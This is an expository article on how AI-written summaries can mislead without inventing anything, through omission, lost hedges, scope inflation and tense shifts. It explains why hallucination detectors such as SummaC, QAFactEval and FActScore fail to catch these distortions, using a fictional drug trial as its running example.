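# Unfaithfulness without fabrication, and why hallucination detectors miss it

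## What faithfulness to a source means

People now use large language models to condense or reword texts that they have no time to read in full, such as the transcript of a medical visit, a long news story or a research paper. A rewritten text is faithful if someone who reads only that text comes away with conclusions that the original supports. Most research on unfaithful rewriting concerns hallucination, in which material turns up that the original does not contain. But a rewritten text can also mislead with nothing invented in it, and methods that search for invented material are poorly placed to notice. A short fictional passage shows the difference:

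> In a 12-week trial, 84 adults aged 65 to 80 with mild hypertension were assigned to drug D or placebo, 42 to each. Mean systolic pressure fell 4 mmHg more on D than on placebo. The authors suggest that D may lower the risk of stroke. Eleven patients on D stopped because of dizziness, against two on placebo.

Here is one summary of it:

> In a 12-week trial of 840 adults aged 65 to 80 with mild hypertension, mean systolic pressure fell 4 mmHg more on drug D than on placebo. The authors suggest that D may lower the risk of stroke. Eleven patients on D and two on placebo stopped treatment because of dizziness.

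And here is another:

> In a 12-week trial of 84 adults aged 65 to 80 with mild hypertension, mean systolic pressure fell 4 mmHg more on drug D than on placebo. D lowers the risk of stroke.

One summary says the trial had 840 patients instead of 84, an error that anyone who compares it with the source will find. A reader who doesn't compare them will be wrong about the trial's size, but will still learn that the stroke benefit is a conjecture and that some patients could not tolerate the drug. The other summary gets every number right, but it is worse for a 78-year-old deciding whether to take D. Its reader will believe that D prevents strokes and won't learn that 11 of the 42 patients on D (26%) stopped taking it because of dizziness, compared with 2 of 42 (5%) on placebo.

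The *source* is the text someone asks an AI system to summarize, simplify or rewrite, and the *output* is the text the system produces from it. A *fabrication* is an entity, event, number or relation in the output that is absent from the source or contradicts it, as 840 does. A *distortion* is a change in what a reader would conclude from the source, made without fabrication. The missing dizziness and the missing "may" are examples of two kinds of distortion, and there are others. "D lowers the risk of stroke" is not a fabricated relation, because the source also links D to stroke and the output changes only how sure the reader should be of that link.

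### Two meanings of hallucination

The word "hallucination" entered the field through machine translation. There it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence, according to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025). *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) gave summarization its standard definition, under which a summary hallucinates if it contains any span of words that the source does not support. The paper separates intrinsic hallucinations, which misrepresent material from the source, from extrinsic ones, which add material from elsewhere. "Systolic pressure rose on D" would be intrinsic, and "The trial took place in Finland" would be extrinsic, since the passage neither confirms nor rules out Finland. Hallucination in this sense is content that contradicts the source or adds to it.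 A *hallucination detector* is any automatic method that scores whether an output is supported by its source or by outside evidence.

Then chatbots began answering questions without a source text, and "hallucination" increasingly came to mean a false claim about the world. *Hallucinations in LLMs*, a survey by Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), defines it as content that is factually incorrect, logically contradictory or fabricated without reliable grounding. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) want to narrow the term to errors that a model states confidently. They audited the text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title at five major conferences from 2021 to 2025 and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error.

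All these definitions concern errors in the text the model wrote, so none covers the missing dizziness. Cossio (2025) comes closest, remarking in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* that intrinsic hallucination can extend to cases where a model omits crucial details from a document. But this fits poorly with the rest of the taxonomy, which defines hallucination as incorrect or fabricated content.

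### Faithfulness and truth

An output is faithful if it agrees with its source and factual if it agrees with the world. *FaithBench* (2024), a collection of summaries for testing hallucination detectors, gives the example of a passage in which water has a smell. An output that repeats this claim is faithful even though the claim is false, and one that corrects it to "water is odorless" is unfaithful.

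The same can happen with drug D if a later, much larger trial shows that D does prevent strokes. The sentence "D lowers the risk of stroke" would then be true, but it would still misreport the paper on the 12-week trial, which only suggested this effect. Looking the claim up in a medical database would settle whether to believe it, but not whether the summary represents its source.

When Maynez and colleagues wrote, an unsupported addition to a summary was usually an error by either standard. Human annotators checked one-sentence news summaries from recurrent, convolutional and early Transformer models, and found that more than 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were also false. Maynez and colleagues still argued for tolerating additions that are true and improve the summary, and noted that the field had no consensus on the matter.

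It still has none, and newer models make the borderline cases more interesting. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an article in which the golfer Jack Nicklaus collects his sixth green jacket. A summary says he won the Masters Tournament six times. That is correct, but it follows from the article only if one knows that the jacket is awarded for winning the Masters. The paper puts claims that depend on outside knowledge in this way in a separate category. Among 2,044 summary sentences from GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-8B and several older models, about 9% on average fell into this category, while outright hallucinations made up about 6% of sentences even for models such as GPT-5.

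Mixing up the standards causes measurable labeling errors. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, had people label 900 answers from Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B for factual correctness, and then had seven language models label the same answers. When instructed to flag whatever the reference answer did not support, the models often flagged true elaborations. Instructing them to judge correctness instead improved agreement with the human labels for most pairings of judge and answering model. That change is right for open questions, but it would usually be wrong for summarization, because the reader wants to know about the source.

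### Entailment

Researchers usually define "support" as *entailment*. One text entails another if the truth of the first guarantees the truth of the second. The drug D passage entails "thirteen patients stopped because of dizziness", although the number thirteen appears nowhere in it. It does not entail "D lowers the risk of stroke", because authors can suggest something and be mistaken, but it does not contradict that sentence either. The standard label for such a pair is neutral, and under strict entailment a neutral claim is unsupported.

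Strict entailment does catch the lost "may", but language technology has long worked with a looser definition. *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (Poliak, 2020) quotes the guidelines for an early and influential dataset, which told annotators to accept an inference that was "very probable (but not completely certain)". It also reproduces an example from MultiNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs for training and testing entailment models. In the first sentence, tax records show that Waters earned around $65,000 in 2000. In the second, his tax records "show clearly" that he earned a lovely $65k. The pair is labelled as entailment even though the second sentence drops "around" and adds "clearly", so training on such examples doesn't teach a model to flag either change.

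Current instructions leave similar room for interpretation. The prompt in *FaithLens* (2025), a detector of unfaithful content, accepts a statement that the document strongly implies, even without explicit support. Graders could reasonably disagree about whether a suggestion from a trial's authors strongly implies that the drug works. A stricter prompt in *Averaging Bias* (2026) requires the source to directly support or trivially entail every factual claim in a sentence. But it also allows stylistic paraphrase, so the grader has to decide whether "may" is a matter of style or fact. Liu and colleagues insist on keeping "X is true" and "X is likely true" as separate claims, but their definition counts only false claims as hallucinations. The drug D passage does not make "D lowers the risk of stroke" false, so their scheme would classify the claim as unknown.

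The dizziness is a different matter, because no tightening of entailment will recover it. Valjakka and colleagues wrote the faithfulness criterion for question answering as a formula, and with a source *S* and an output *O* in place of their reference and answer, it becomes:

*H*(*S*, *O*) = 1 if *O* contains some claim *c* that *S* does not entail; otherwise *H*(*S*, *O*) = 0.

A value of 1 means the output contains a hallucination. The formula covers only the claims in the output, so deleting a claim can change a 1 to a 0 but never a 0 to a 1, as long as the remaining claims keep their meaning. An empty output scores 0. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) notes that an omitted fact "leaves no output span to verify".

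A model can score well on faithfulness without answering the question. *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) describes a test in which models had to retrieve facts from long documents and were warned against making things up. With the warning, ChatGPT-5-mini's faithfulness scores rose towards perfect in the same conditions where it failed to extract the facts at all, because it was refusing to answer.

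### Precision and recall

Two fractions separate what the formula runs together. *Precision* is the share of the claims in an output that have support. *Recall* is the share of the facts that the output should contain which it does contain. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, define both over atomic claims, short statements that each carry one piece of information:

precision = supported claims in the output ÷ all claims in the output

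recall = important source facts that the output covers ÷ all important source facts

(Their evidence comes from retrieved documents; for a summary, the source plays that part.)

The summary with 840 adults splits into eight claims: the length of the trial, the number of participants, their age, their condition, the fall in blood pressure, the authors' suggestion about stroke, and the two dizziness counts. The source supports seven of them. The other summary splits into six claims. The verdict on the sixth, which is about stroke, depends on how strictly the evaluator reads the source. To measure recall, suppose four facts matter: who took part, what happened to their blood pressure, the possible effect on stroke, and the patients who stopped because of dizziness.

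| Summary | Precision, strict entailment | Precision, looser reading | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 840 adults | 7/8 (88%) | 7/8 (88%) | 4/4 (100%) |
| No dizziness, "D lowers the risk of stroke" | 5/6 (83%) | 6/6 (100%) | 3/4 (75%) |

On the looser reading, precision ranks the more misleading summary first. Recall ranks it second, but only because it omits the dizziness. The inflated stroke claim doesn't lower its recall, because "D lowers the risk" implies the weaker claim that D may lower it. A summary can therefore have good recall and still overstate its source, so an evaluator needs strict precision as well.

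Recall is also the harder of the two to define, because a summary has to leave things out and someone must decide which facts belong in the denominator. Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, consider it practically impossible to draw up a definitive list of required facts for an open question, so they measure coverage against a fixed set of texts, after filtering for relevance. Jafari and colleagues have a language model rate each fact for its relevance to the query and its centrality to the topic, then use those ratings to weight recall. If the dizziness counted three times as much as each of the other facts, recall for the summary without it would drop from 75% to 50%. How much it should count depends on the reader, and a pharmacologist interested only in blood pressure might give it no weight.

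Many evaluators avoid the problem by measuring only precision. The checking prompt in *MEMOIR* (2026), a memory system for AI agents, describes itself as "a hallucination check, not a completeness check". *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reproduces the instructions for an LLM judge (a language model prompted to grade texts) used on AI-written clinical notes. The instructions forbid the judge to flag information that is in the transcript but missing from the note. Other evaluators measure more than precision. The grading prompt in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) scores informativeness and faithfulness separately, and a checklist in *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) tests whether an omission makes something in the summary misleading, such as a decision reported without its condition. This test is narrower than recall and probably closer to what a reader cares about.

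Researchers often grade detectors by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a detector scores a random bad case as worse than a random good one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The result depends on which cases annotators label as bad. If they label only fabrications, the summary that omits the dizziness counts as good, and a detector that rates it as faithful gets a higher AUROC.

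### Where the difference matters

Doctors rely on clinical notes to learn what happened at visits they didn't attend. Suppose a patient mentions a bad reaction to penicillin and the note omits it, but every sentence in the note is accurate. The next doctor who reads it has no reason to check the recording of the visit, if one still exists.

Many people who read a news summary will never open the article. If an article reports that prosecutors allege fraud and the company denies it, a summary that omits the denial and states the allegation as fact can ruin someone, even if every name and amount in it is correct.

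Omissions from research findings are hard to catch partly because the people who act on a finding (patients, journalists, officials, doctors outside the specialty) are often the least able to guess which qualification is missing. They can search the paper for the figure of 840 if they doubt it, but they won't know to look for the dizziness if they have never heard about it.

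## Kinds of distortion that invent nothing

There are at least five ways to misreport the drug D trial without making anything up, including leaving out the dizziness and dropping the "may". The table shows each with a very small change to the passage, except for misleading arrangement, which requires at least two statements. Sentences that a variant does not mention are unchanged.

| Kind | What the output does | Drug D variant | What a reader would wrongly conclude |
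|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | Leaves out source information whose absence changes what a reader would conclude or do | The passage without its last sentence | Patients tolerated D well |
| Certainty inflation: lost hedge | Expresses a claim with more confidence than the source does | "The authors suggest that D lowers the risk of stroke." | The authors think the stroke benefit is real, not just possible |
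| Certainty inflation: lost attribution | Presents one party's view as common knowledge | "D may lower the risk of stroke." | Doctors in general think D might prevent strokes |
| Certainty inflation: association to cause | Says that one thing produced another when the source only reports that they went together | "Dizziness from D made eleven patients stop, against two on placebo." | D caused all eleven withdrawals, although about two of those patients would probably have stopped on placebo too |
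| Scope inflation | Makes a claim cover more people, cases or conditions than the source does | "The authors suggest that D may lower the risk of stroke at any age." | A 45-year-old has as much reason to take D as a 70-year-old |
| Tense shift | Restates a past observation as something that holds in general | "Mean systolic pressure falls 4 mmHg more on D than on placebo." | New patients can expect the same result |
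| Misleading arrangement | Selects or orders true statements so that together they suggest something the source does not support | "Two patients on placebo stopped because of dizziness. Pressure fell more on D." | D beats placebo on dizziness as well as on blood pressure |

Certainty inflation needs several rows because writers mark doubt in several ways. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, list hedges such as "may" and "could", noncommittal verbs such as "suggest" and "appear", and attributions such as "according to". In their medical example, a radiology report offered chronic obstructive pulmonary disease as one possible explanation for extra space behind a patient's breastbone, but a paraphrase by Qwen3-8B attributed the space to the disease. A doctor who relied on the paraphrase might start treating the disease too soon.

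The step from association to cause fits less neatly under this heading. Wührl, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings*, compared findings in papers with news stories and tweets about them, all written by people, and had annotators judge causality and certainty separately. One of their examples shows why. A paper confidently reported a correlation between fathers' conversations about weight and adolescents' dieting, and the media version said that talking to kids about their weight "could" cause eating disorders. The relation became stronger while the wording became less certain. (The fathers also became parents and the adolescents became kids, so the sentence inflates scope as well.)

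A causal link missing from the source is fabricated if the source never connects the two things. The drug D passage does connect D with dizziness, by comparing the two groups, and the variant only restates that comparison as a causal claim.

The arrangement in the last row depends on omitting the eleven patients on D who felt dizzy. Giving only the placebo count leaves the reader with a false belief about which pill makes people dizzy, whereas omitting both counts would only leave the reader uninformed. Real outputs often combine several kinds of distortion. For example, "D lowers blood pressure" changes the tense, drops the age group and omits that the difference was only 4 mmHg.

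### What the source still entails

Even a checker that judged strict entailment perfectly would pass omission, because deleting a whole statement gives it nothing new to check. It would also pass misleading arrangement, because the source entails any selection of its own statements, in any order. The false part comes from the reader, who reasonably assumes that a writer who mentions dizziness on placebo would have mentioned worse dizziness on D. The text doesn't state this, so the checker has no claim to reject, and a better language model would not change that.

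A single connecting word can determine whether a checker flags a summary. Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?*, describe a city report that mentions a shortage of downtown parking in one section and plans for a new garage in another. A summary says that the city is building the garage *because* demand exceeds supply. A perfect checker would flag this, since the report never gives that reason. If the summary put the same two facts side by side without "because", most readers would still infer the reason, but the checker would have nothing to flag.

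### What the source does not entail

A lost hedge is different because the passage doesn't entail the variant in the table. That D *may* lower the risk of stroke doesn't imply that it does. The same is true of strengthened quantifiers, since a report that some patients slept better doesn't imply that most did. A perfect checker would flag both changes, but a real one may miss them, especially if it was trained on examples like the MultiNLI pair about Waters's income.

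Small additions can have the same effect. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to pad sentences without changing their meaning, so that they could compare harmless edits with harmful ones. The model added filler such as "in practice" and "as is well known", the second of which also asserts that experts agree. For 31 of the first 46 padded pairs, at least two of the three human annotators thought that one sentence claimed more than the other.

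Chen and colleagues describe overstatement in a way that conflicts with the logic above. In their view, a claim with too wide a scope is not unsupported, so a metric that scores support is "silent by construction, not by weakness". But in one of their own examples, a method that may improve performance in one basin becomes a method that improves performance in all basins. Evidence from one basin doesn't entail a claim about all of them, so a strict entailment metric would reject the wider claim. Their description does fit metrics that accept a claim when the source contains something similar, and many real detectors may work that way. The disagreement matters in practice because stricter prompts or better training data could in principle teach an entailment checker to catch a widened claim, but not an omission.

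### Why a deleted qualifier can go either way

Deleting a few words usually looks like omission, and sometimes it is nothing more. In other sentences the same deletion produces a claim that the source does not entail:

| Source | Output | Entailed? |
|---|---|---|
| 42 adults aged 65 to 80 took D. | 42 adults took D. | Yes |
| All adults aged 65 to 80 can take D safely. | All adults can take D safely. | No |
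| No patient under 70 felt dizzy. | No patient felt dizzy. | No |
| The trial showed that D lowered blood pressure. | D lowered blood pressure. | Yes |
| The authors suggest that D lowers the risk of stroke. | D lowers the risk of stroke. | No |

The age limit matters in this way because adults aged 65 to 80 are a subset of all adults. If at least 42 members of the subset took D, then at least 42 members of the larger set did. Counts of this kind and statements that something exists survive when the group grows. Statements about *all* or *no* members do not, because the larger group contains people the source said nothing about. In symbols, with *O* for the older adults and *A* for all adults, where *O* ⊂ *A*:

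"at least 42 of *O* took D" entails "at least 42 of *A* took D"

"every member of *O* tolerates D" does not entail "every member of *A* tolerates D"

Removing an attribution can make a true sentence false when the verb is "suggest", "claim" or "allege", because people often suggest, claim and allege things that are false. Removing "showed that" leaves a true sentence true, because nobody can show something that is false.

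A deletion can mislead readers even when the source entails the shortened sentence. A summary might drop the same age limit from two sentences, leaving "42 adults took D" and "All adults can take D safely". The first deletion is an omission, which may lead a reader to picture people in their forties. The second is scope inflation, because the source does not entail the broader claim. Whether an entailment checker can detect the missing age limit depends on the grammar of the original sentence, and hardly at all on how much the reader needed it.

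Classifications differ here too. Chen and colleagues sort their edits by *scope* (how many situations a claim covers) and *strength* (how firmly it commits to each), and they put removed conditions under strength. Under the table's definitions, removing conditions is scope inflation because the claim then covers more cases. They also put tense shifts under scope, but the table lists these separately because readers don't always take the present tense as a wider claim.

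### Generics and the present tense

Sometimes even a perfect checker could not determine whether an output is faithful, because people disagree about what the output asserts. Most of these cases involve *generics*, unquantified statements about a whole category. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, point out that "children like sweets" may refer to some, most or all children.

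The generic claim "D lowers blood pressure in older adults" could mean "some older adults" or "most". The trial found an average difference of 4 mmHg, which would result if D lowered pressure by 12 mmHg in 14 of the 42 patients who took it and did nothing for the other 28 (14 × 12 ÷ 42 = 4). In that case the claim would be true if it meant "some" and false if it meant "most". Because the passage reports only the average, readers can't tell how many patients benefited or whether the claim is true in both senses.

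Some readers also take the same generic to apply more widely than others do. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed 18 conclusions from psychology and medicine to 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees. Each conclusion appeared as a generic, in the past tense or with a hedge, and participants rated how widely it applied, from "only to the people studied" to "all people". Laypeople thought generics applied more widely, and found them more credible, than most scientists did. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, which answered the same questions, gave even higher ratings. A scientist could therefore approve a summary written in generics in good faith, and a lay reader could take it as a much broader claim than the paper made.

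The present tense causes a similar problem. Peters and Chin-Yee regard past-tense results as narrower because they refer to a particular sample and don't extend the finding to the present. Chen and colleagues had three annotators compare their edited sentences with the originals, without knowing which was which. A majority judged that the edited sentence claimed more in 31 of 32 cases where a quantifier was strengthened, but in only 26 of 45 where the tense was shifted. Any two annotators agreed with each other on about 85% of the tense shifts, so the lower figure is mainly due to shifts that didn't seem to widen the claim, rather than to disagreement between annotators. Chen and colleagues blame the model that wrote the edits. Another possible reason is that scientists routinely report single results in the present tense, so readers of "the method outperforms the baseline" supply "in this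 experiment" themselves.

Peters and Chin-Yee accept that broad claims are often warranted and that the public wants to know what a result means now. They still judge a summary against its source, because someone who asks for a summary wants to know what the text concluded. They also count a summary as overgeneralizing when it turns a finding into advice, such as "doctors should prescribe D". In the drug D case this would be closer to fabrication, since the passage gives no advice that a summary could exaggerate.

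### What earlier typologies leave out

Researchers had categories for some of these errors before chatbots were common. Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, sorted errors in news summaries by older neural networks, including BART and several recurrent models, into seven types:

- a wrong relation, such as a regulator rejecting a vaccine that it approved
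- a wrong entity
- a wrong circumstance, such as time, place or modality
- a pronoun that refers to the wrong thing or to nothing
- a wrong link between statements, such as a false cause or order of events
- information from outside the article
- grammar so bad that the sentence has no clear meaning

A lost "may" would be an error of circumstance, because it changes the modality, which covers whether something is actual or only possible. Many causal overstatements would be wrong links. The list does not include omission, although Pagnoni and colleagues considered the list complete because only about 1% of errors fell outside it. Omissions could not show up in that 1%, because annotators judged whether each sentence in a summary was factual and chose an error type only if it was not, so they never assessed what the summary had left out.

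In *HALOGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) sorted newer models' errors into the same types. They examined 100 statements that an automatic checker had flagged in summaries by the better-scoring models they tested, including GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B. They found that 83% misrepresented something in the article and 17% brought in something from elsewhere. They had excluded statements for which entailment was ambiguous, which presumably removed the arguable generics.

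Ravichander and colleagues used a different scheme for simplified texts. They again took 100 flagged statements from the better-scoring models. Of these, 49% inserted information, 49% substituted it and 7% deleted it, with some statements in more than one category. The 7% figure doesn't measure how often models delete important information, because a deletion counted only if it left an unsupported statement behind, as when a claim about older adults becomes a claim about all adults. If a model had deleted a warning and left every other sentence intact, the checker would not have flagged it.

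The scheme of Wührl and colleagues is closest to the table above. It covers causality, certainty, generality and sensationalism, but it also has no category for omission. Their example for generality is a report that extends a finding about seniors with type 2 diabetes to everyone with diabetes. The table has no row for sensationalism because excited language can leave a reader's conclusions about the evidence unchanged. Annotators found these categories hard to judge. Their agreement on both causality and generality had a kappa of about 0.2, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

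Koupaee and colleagues treat such disagreement as a finding in itself. They call a summary sentence ambiguous if it has several correct readings that lead to opposite verdicts on its faithfulness. Professional linguists looked for such sentences in summaries of meetings and classed 131 of 770 (17%) as ambiguous. The linguists' agreement on whether a sentence was ambiguous was only about 0.40 (kappa), and it rose to about 0.73 after two experts reviewed every case.

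Their 16 types of ambiguity cover unstated reasoning, unclear or shifted meaning, and lost or altered context, with one type for everything else. Stripped qualifications count as lost context. In one example, a security expert imagines a hostile state attacking the power grid and says that this could leave millions without electricity for weeks, but adds that she is not predicting an attack. The summary says that an expert warned that millions could be left without power because of cyberattacks. This can be defended as a statement about what is possible, but it omits that the attack was hypothetical, so readers will probably think that she expects one.

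*FaithBench* also allows for doubtful cases, dividing unsupported content into *unwanted*, *benign* (absent from the source but acceptable, for instance because it is common knowledge) and *questionable*. Annotators' agreement on whole summaries was 0.748 for the labels "consistent" and "unwanted", and 0.58 once "questionable" was added. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) keeps these labels. They help with borderline additions, but they apply only to words that are in the summary.

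### Is a dropped qualifier a hallucination?

Ravichander and colleagues define a hallucination in a summary as any statement that the source does not entail, even if it is true. By this definition, "D lowers the risk of stroke" is a hallucination. The definition is simple, and it gives developers who already track a hallucination rate a reason to fix overstatement. It also reflects the harm, since a patient who takes D believing that it prevents strokes is not helped by the fact that the drug and the trial are real.

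Belem and colleagues would rather keep certainty apart from factuality. They argue that "X may cause Y" and "X causes Y" can express the same meaning with different confidence, and they propose the term *epistemic faithfulness* for preserving that confidence. Their claim about meaning is hard to accept, since the first sentence can be true when the second is false. But there is a better argument for measuring certainty separately, which is that it can change in both directions. They define the change as

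δ = *c*(output) − *c*(source),

where *c* is the certainty that a text expresses, from 0 to 1. A lost hedge makes δ positive. Now suppose that an output says blood pressure "may have fallen" more on D. This makes δ negative, because the trial measured the fall and the reader now has less reason to believe in it. The source still entails the weaker statement, so the output contains no hallucination even by the broad definition. Calling lost hedges hallucinations would thus cover only half of the problem.

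Annotators who are asked to mark "hallucinations" and think of them as made-up facts will probably not mark a missing "may", whether or not the formal definition covers it. Their instructions should mention lost hedges explicitly, whichever category they come under.

### Is omission unfaithful?

One objection to calling omission unfaithful is that every summary omits things. Koupaee and colleagues had several copies of a language model debate whether a summary was faithful, and told them that a summary sentence need not cover every aspect of the document. The debates caught more errors but also raised more false alarms. Koupaee and colleagues suspect that the models labeled some summaries unfaithful for superficial reasons, including "omission of details". Ravichander and colleagues also treat coverage as a separate quality, and acknowledge that their metrics don't measure it. On this view,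 the summary that leaves out the dizziness is faithful but incomplete.

Yet omission keeps reappearing in definitions of faithfulness. Koupaee and colleagues count the omission of "key background information" as lost context when it changes how a reader would interpret the rest. They contrast this with a summary of a study on coffee and memory in older people, which leaves out the call for more research. They consider the summary's hedging sufficient because it says that the research "suggests" coffee "may" help. Peters and Chin-Yee attribute some overgeneralization directly to models omitting details that limit a conclusion.

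These judgments all depend on how the missing words would have affected the reader, which also answers the objection. A summary of the drug D passage can leave out that 42 patients were assigned to each group without changing what most readers would think of the drug. If the same readers learned about the eleven patients who stopped, many would reconsider whether D was worth taking, so only leaving out those patients counts as an omission in the sense of the table. Lack of space is rarely a good excuse, since "D lowered blood pressure slightly, but more patients stopped because of dizziness" is only 12 words.

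It still makes sense to score omissions separately from unsupported claims, just as recall is measured separately from precision. With a combined score, a model could make up for overstating the stroke benefit by mentioning the dizziness.

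## How hallucination detectors reach a verdict

Most hallucination detectors divide the output into pieces, such as sentences or atomic claims, score how well some evidence supports each piece, and combine the scores into a verdict. All the main designs date from before 2025, and newer detectors mostly refine them or run them with newer models.

### Entailment between sentences

An entailment model takes two texts and estimates the probability that the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Early attempts to use such models on summaries did little better than guessing. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) attributes this to the models having learned from pairs of single sentences, while researchers were giving them whole articles. In one example, a model put the probability that an article entailed a three-sentence summary at 0.91, although nothing in the article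 supported the last sentence. When Laban and colleagues compared the same texts sentence by sentence, the highest entailment score for that sentence was 0.04.

Their method therefore scores every pair of sentences. Let *s*₁, *s*₂, … be the sentences of the source and *o*₁ to *o*ₙ those of the output, and let *E*(*s*ᵢ, *o*ⱼ) be the probability that *s*ᵢ entails *o*ⱼ. Then

score(*S*, *O*) = (1/*n*) Σⱼ maxᵢ *E*(*s*ᵢ, *o*ⱼ).

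The detector gives each output sentence its highest support score from anywhere in the source, then averages these scores. A trained variant, SummaC-Conv, replaces the maximum with a learned function of all the scores for a sentence, but it also averages over output sentences.

AlignScore, from 2023, uses the same method with longer passages. According to Wang, Kulkarni and Qi (2024), in *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency*, it splits the source into chunks of about 350 tokens (words or parts of words), takes each output sentence's highest score against any chunk, and averages these scores. *MiniCheck* (2024) introduced a small model that compares each output sentence with one or more whole documents. The model counts a sentence as supported if it scores above 0.5 against at least one document.

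These methods are still in use. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of detectors, includes one that splits the output into atomic claims and finds the source passage most similar to each. It then computes

hallucination score = 1 − (1/*N*) Σⱼ *P*(*e*ⱼ entails *c*ⱼ),

where *c*ⱼ is one of the *N* claims and *e*ⱼ is the passage chosen for it. An even cheaper detector in *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026) gives an entailment model the start of the source and the whole output at once.

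Harary, Hirsch and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixNLI*, moved the check into the writing itself. They count an unfinished sentence as entailed if some sensible way of finishing it would be. "D lowers" passes for the drug D passage, because the next words could be "systolic pressure", but "D lowers the risk of stroke" does not. While a language model is writing, their small entailment model estimates the probability *p* that the source entails the text so far plus each candidate for the next token. If *p* is below 0.5, they change the candidate's score as follows:

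new score = old score + λ log(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

The logarithm is negative when *p* is below 0.5, so unsupported continuations become less likely. λ sets the strength of the penalty. Harary and colleagues graded the finished summaries with a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck and reported the share of sentences it accepted. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on a set of BBC news articles, the penalty raised that share from 76% to 82%.

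### Questions and answers

Fabbri, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *QAFactEval*, compare facts by asking questions. Their detector picks noun phrases from the summary and generates a question for each, with that phrase as the expected answer. Another model then answers the question from the source. In their toy example, the Knicks beat the Rockets in the source and the Bucks in the summary. The phrase "the Bucks" leads to the question "Who did the Knicks beat?", the source gives "the Rockets", and the mismatch lowers the score:

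score(*S*, *O*) = (1/*K*) Σₖ overlap(*a*ₖ, *b*ₖ).

Here *a*ₖ is one of the *K* phrases from the summary and *b*ₖ is the answer from the source. The overlap is 0 if the source does not answer the question.

For "D lowers the risk of stroke", the natural questions are "What lowers the risk of stroke?" and "What does D lower?" The source sentence, in which the authors suggest that D *may* lower the risk of stroke, contains both answers word for word. No question will have "may" as its answer, because it isn't a noun phrase. The detector can catch the overstatement only if the answering model rejects a suggestion as an answer, which seems unlikely for a model trained to find matching phrases.

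### Atomic claims

A sentence often mixes supported and unsupported information. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, found this in 40% of the sentences that ChatGPT wrote in short biographies, so they split the text into atomic claims. Their score is precision, the share of claims that the evidence supports. They acknowledge that it ignores recall, and that a model may score higher by writing fewer facts. Every claim also has the same weight, so in the drug D summary an error about the length of the trial lowers the score as much as an error about stroke. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, keeps the formula and equal weights. *CLATTER* (2025) uses a stricter rule, in which a language model splits a claim into components and accepts it only if the document entails all of them.

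### Span taggers and LLM judges

Some detectors use span tagging, which marks the words in an output that lack support. *TRUE* (2022), a comparison of detectors, describes CTC, an early detector trained to recognize tokens that another language model had made up. CTC scores each token and averages the scores. Span tagging is still an active field, and *SHAM-Bench* (2026) tests it on several tasks.

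A tagger can highlight "840", but it can't highlight a "may" that has been deleted. It could mark "lowers" instead if its developers and annotators agreed that this word counts as the error. *SHAM-Bench* classifies missed spans in a way that makes such errors easy to overlook. Its category for misses that may be the annotators' fault covers spans that are a "modest inference" from the source and spans that are only a discourse marker. Someone could put an unsupported "because" in this category and excuse the detector for missing it.

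LLM judges are more flexible because they can describe an error in ordinary language. A judge could write, for example, "the summary states as fact what the authors only suggest". Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B list every inconsistency in a summary. They recommend this approach over multi-stage pipelines, partly because neither spans nor atomic claims can express every kind of error.

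A detector's output depends on its instructions. Peisakhovsky and colleagues told the models to check only facts that appeared in the summary, and counted reports of missing information as false alarms. These reports were among the most frequent false alarms, so the models did detect omissions, but a developer following this benchmark would train them to stop reporting them.

A judge may not have the source. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) includes a "blind" judge that receives only a question and an answer. Its prompt lists invented names, dates and statistics as warning signs, along with false confidence about uncertain topics. Looking for false confidence might catch some overstatement, but the judge can't check whether an answer states a claim more strongly than its source does.

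### Checking against outside evidence

Other detectors look claims up in an encyclopedia or on the web. Min and colleagues checked biographies against Wikipedia, and the extraction rules in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) specify claims that a checker could assess with Wikipedia or Google Search. These detectors use the same formulas, with outside evidence in place of the source.

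As a result, some inflated claims are certain to pass. Once a later trial has shown that drug D prevents strokes, the claim "D lowers the risk of stroke" gets the highest score, because the calculation doesn't use the 12-week paper.

Outside evidence can still reveal a lost attribution if it includes that attribution. In 2023, Min and colleagues examined 30 unsupported claims from PerplexityAI and found that five were subjective statements. One called the actor Chadwick Boseman's achievements heroic, an opinion Wikipedia attributes to a writer for *The Guardian*.

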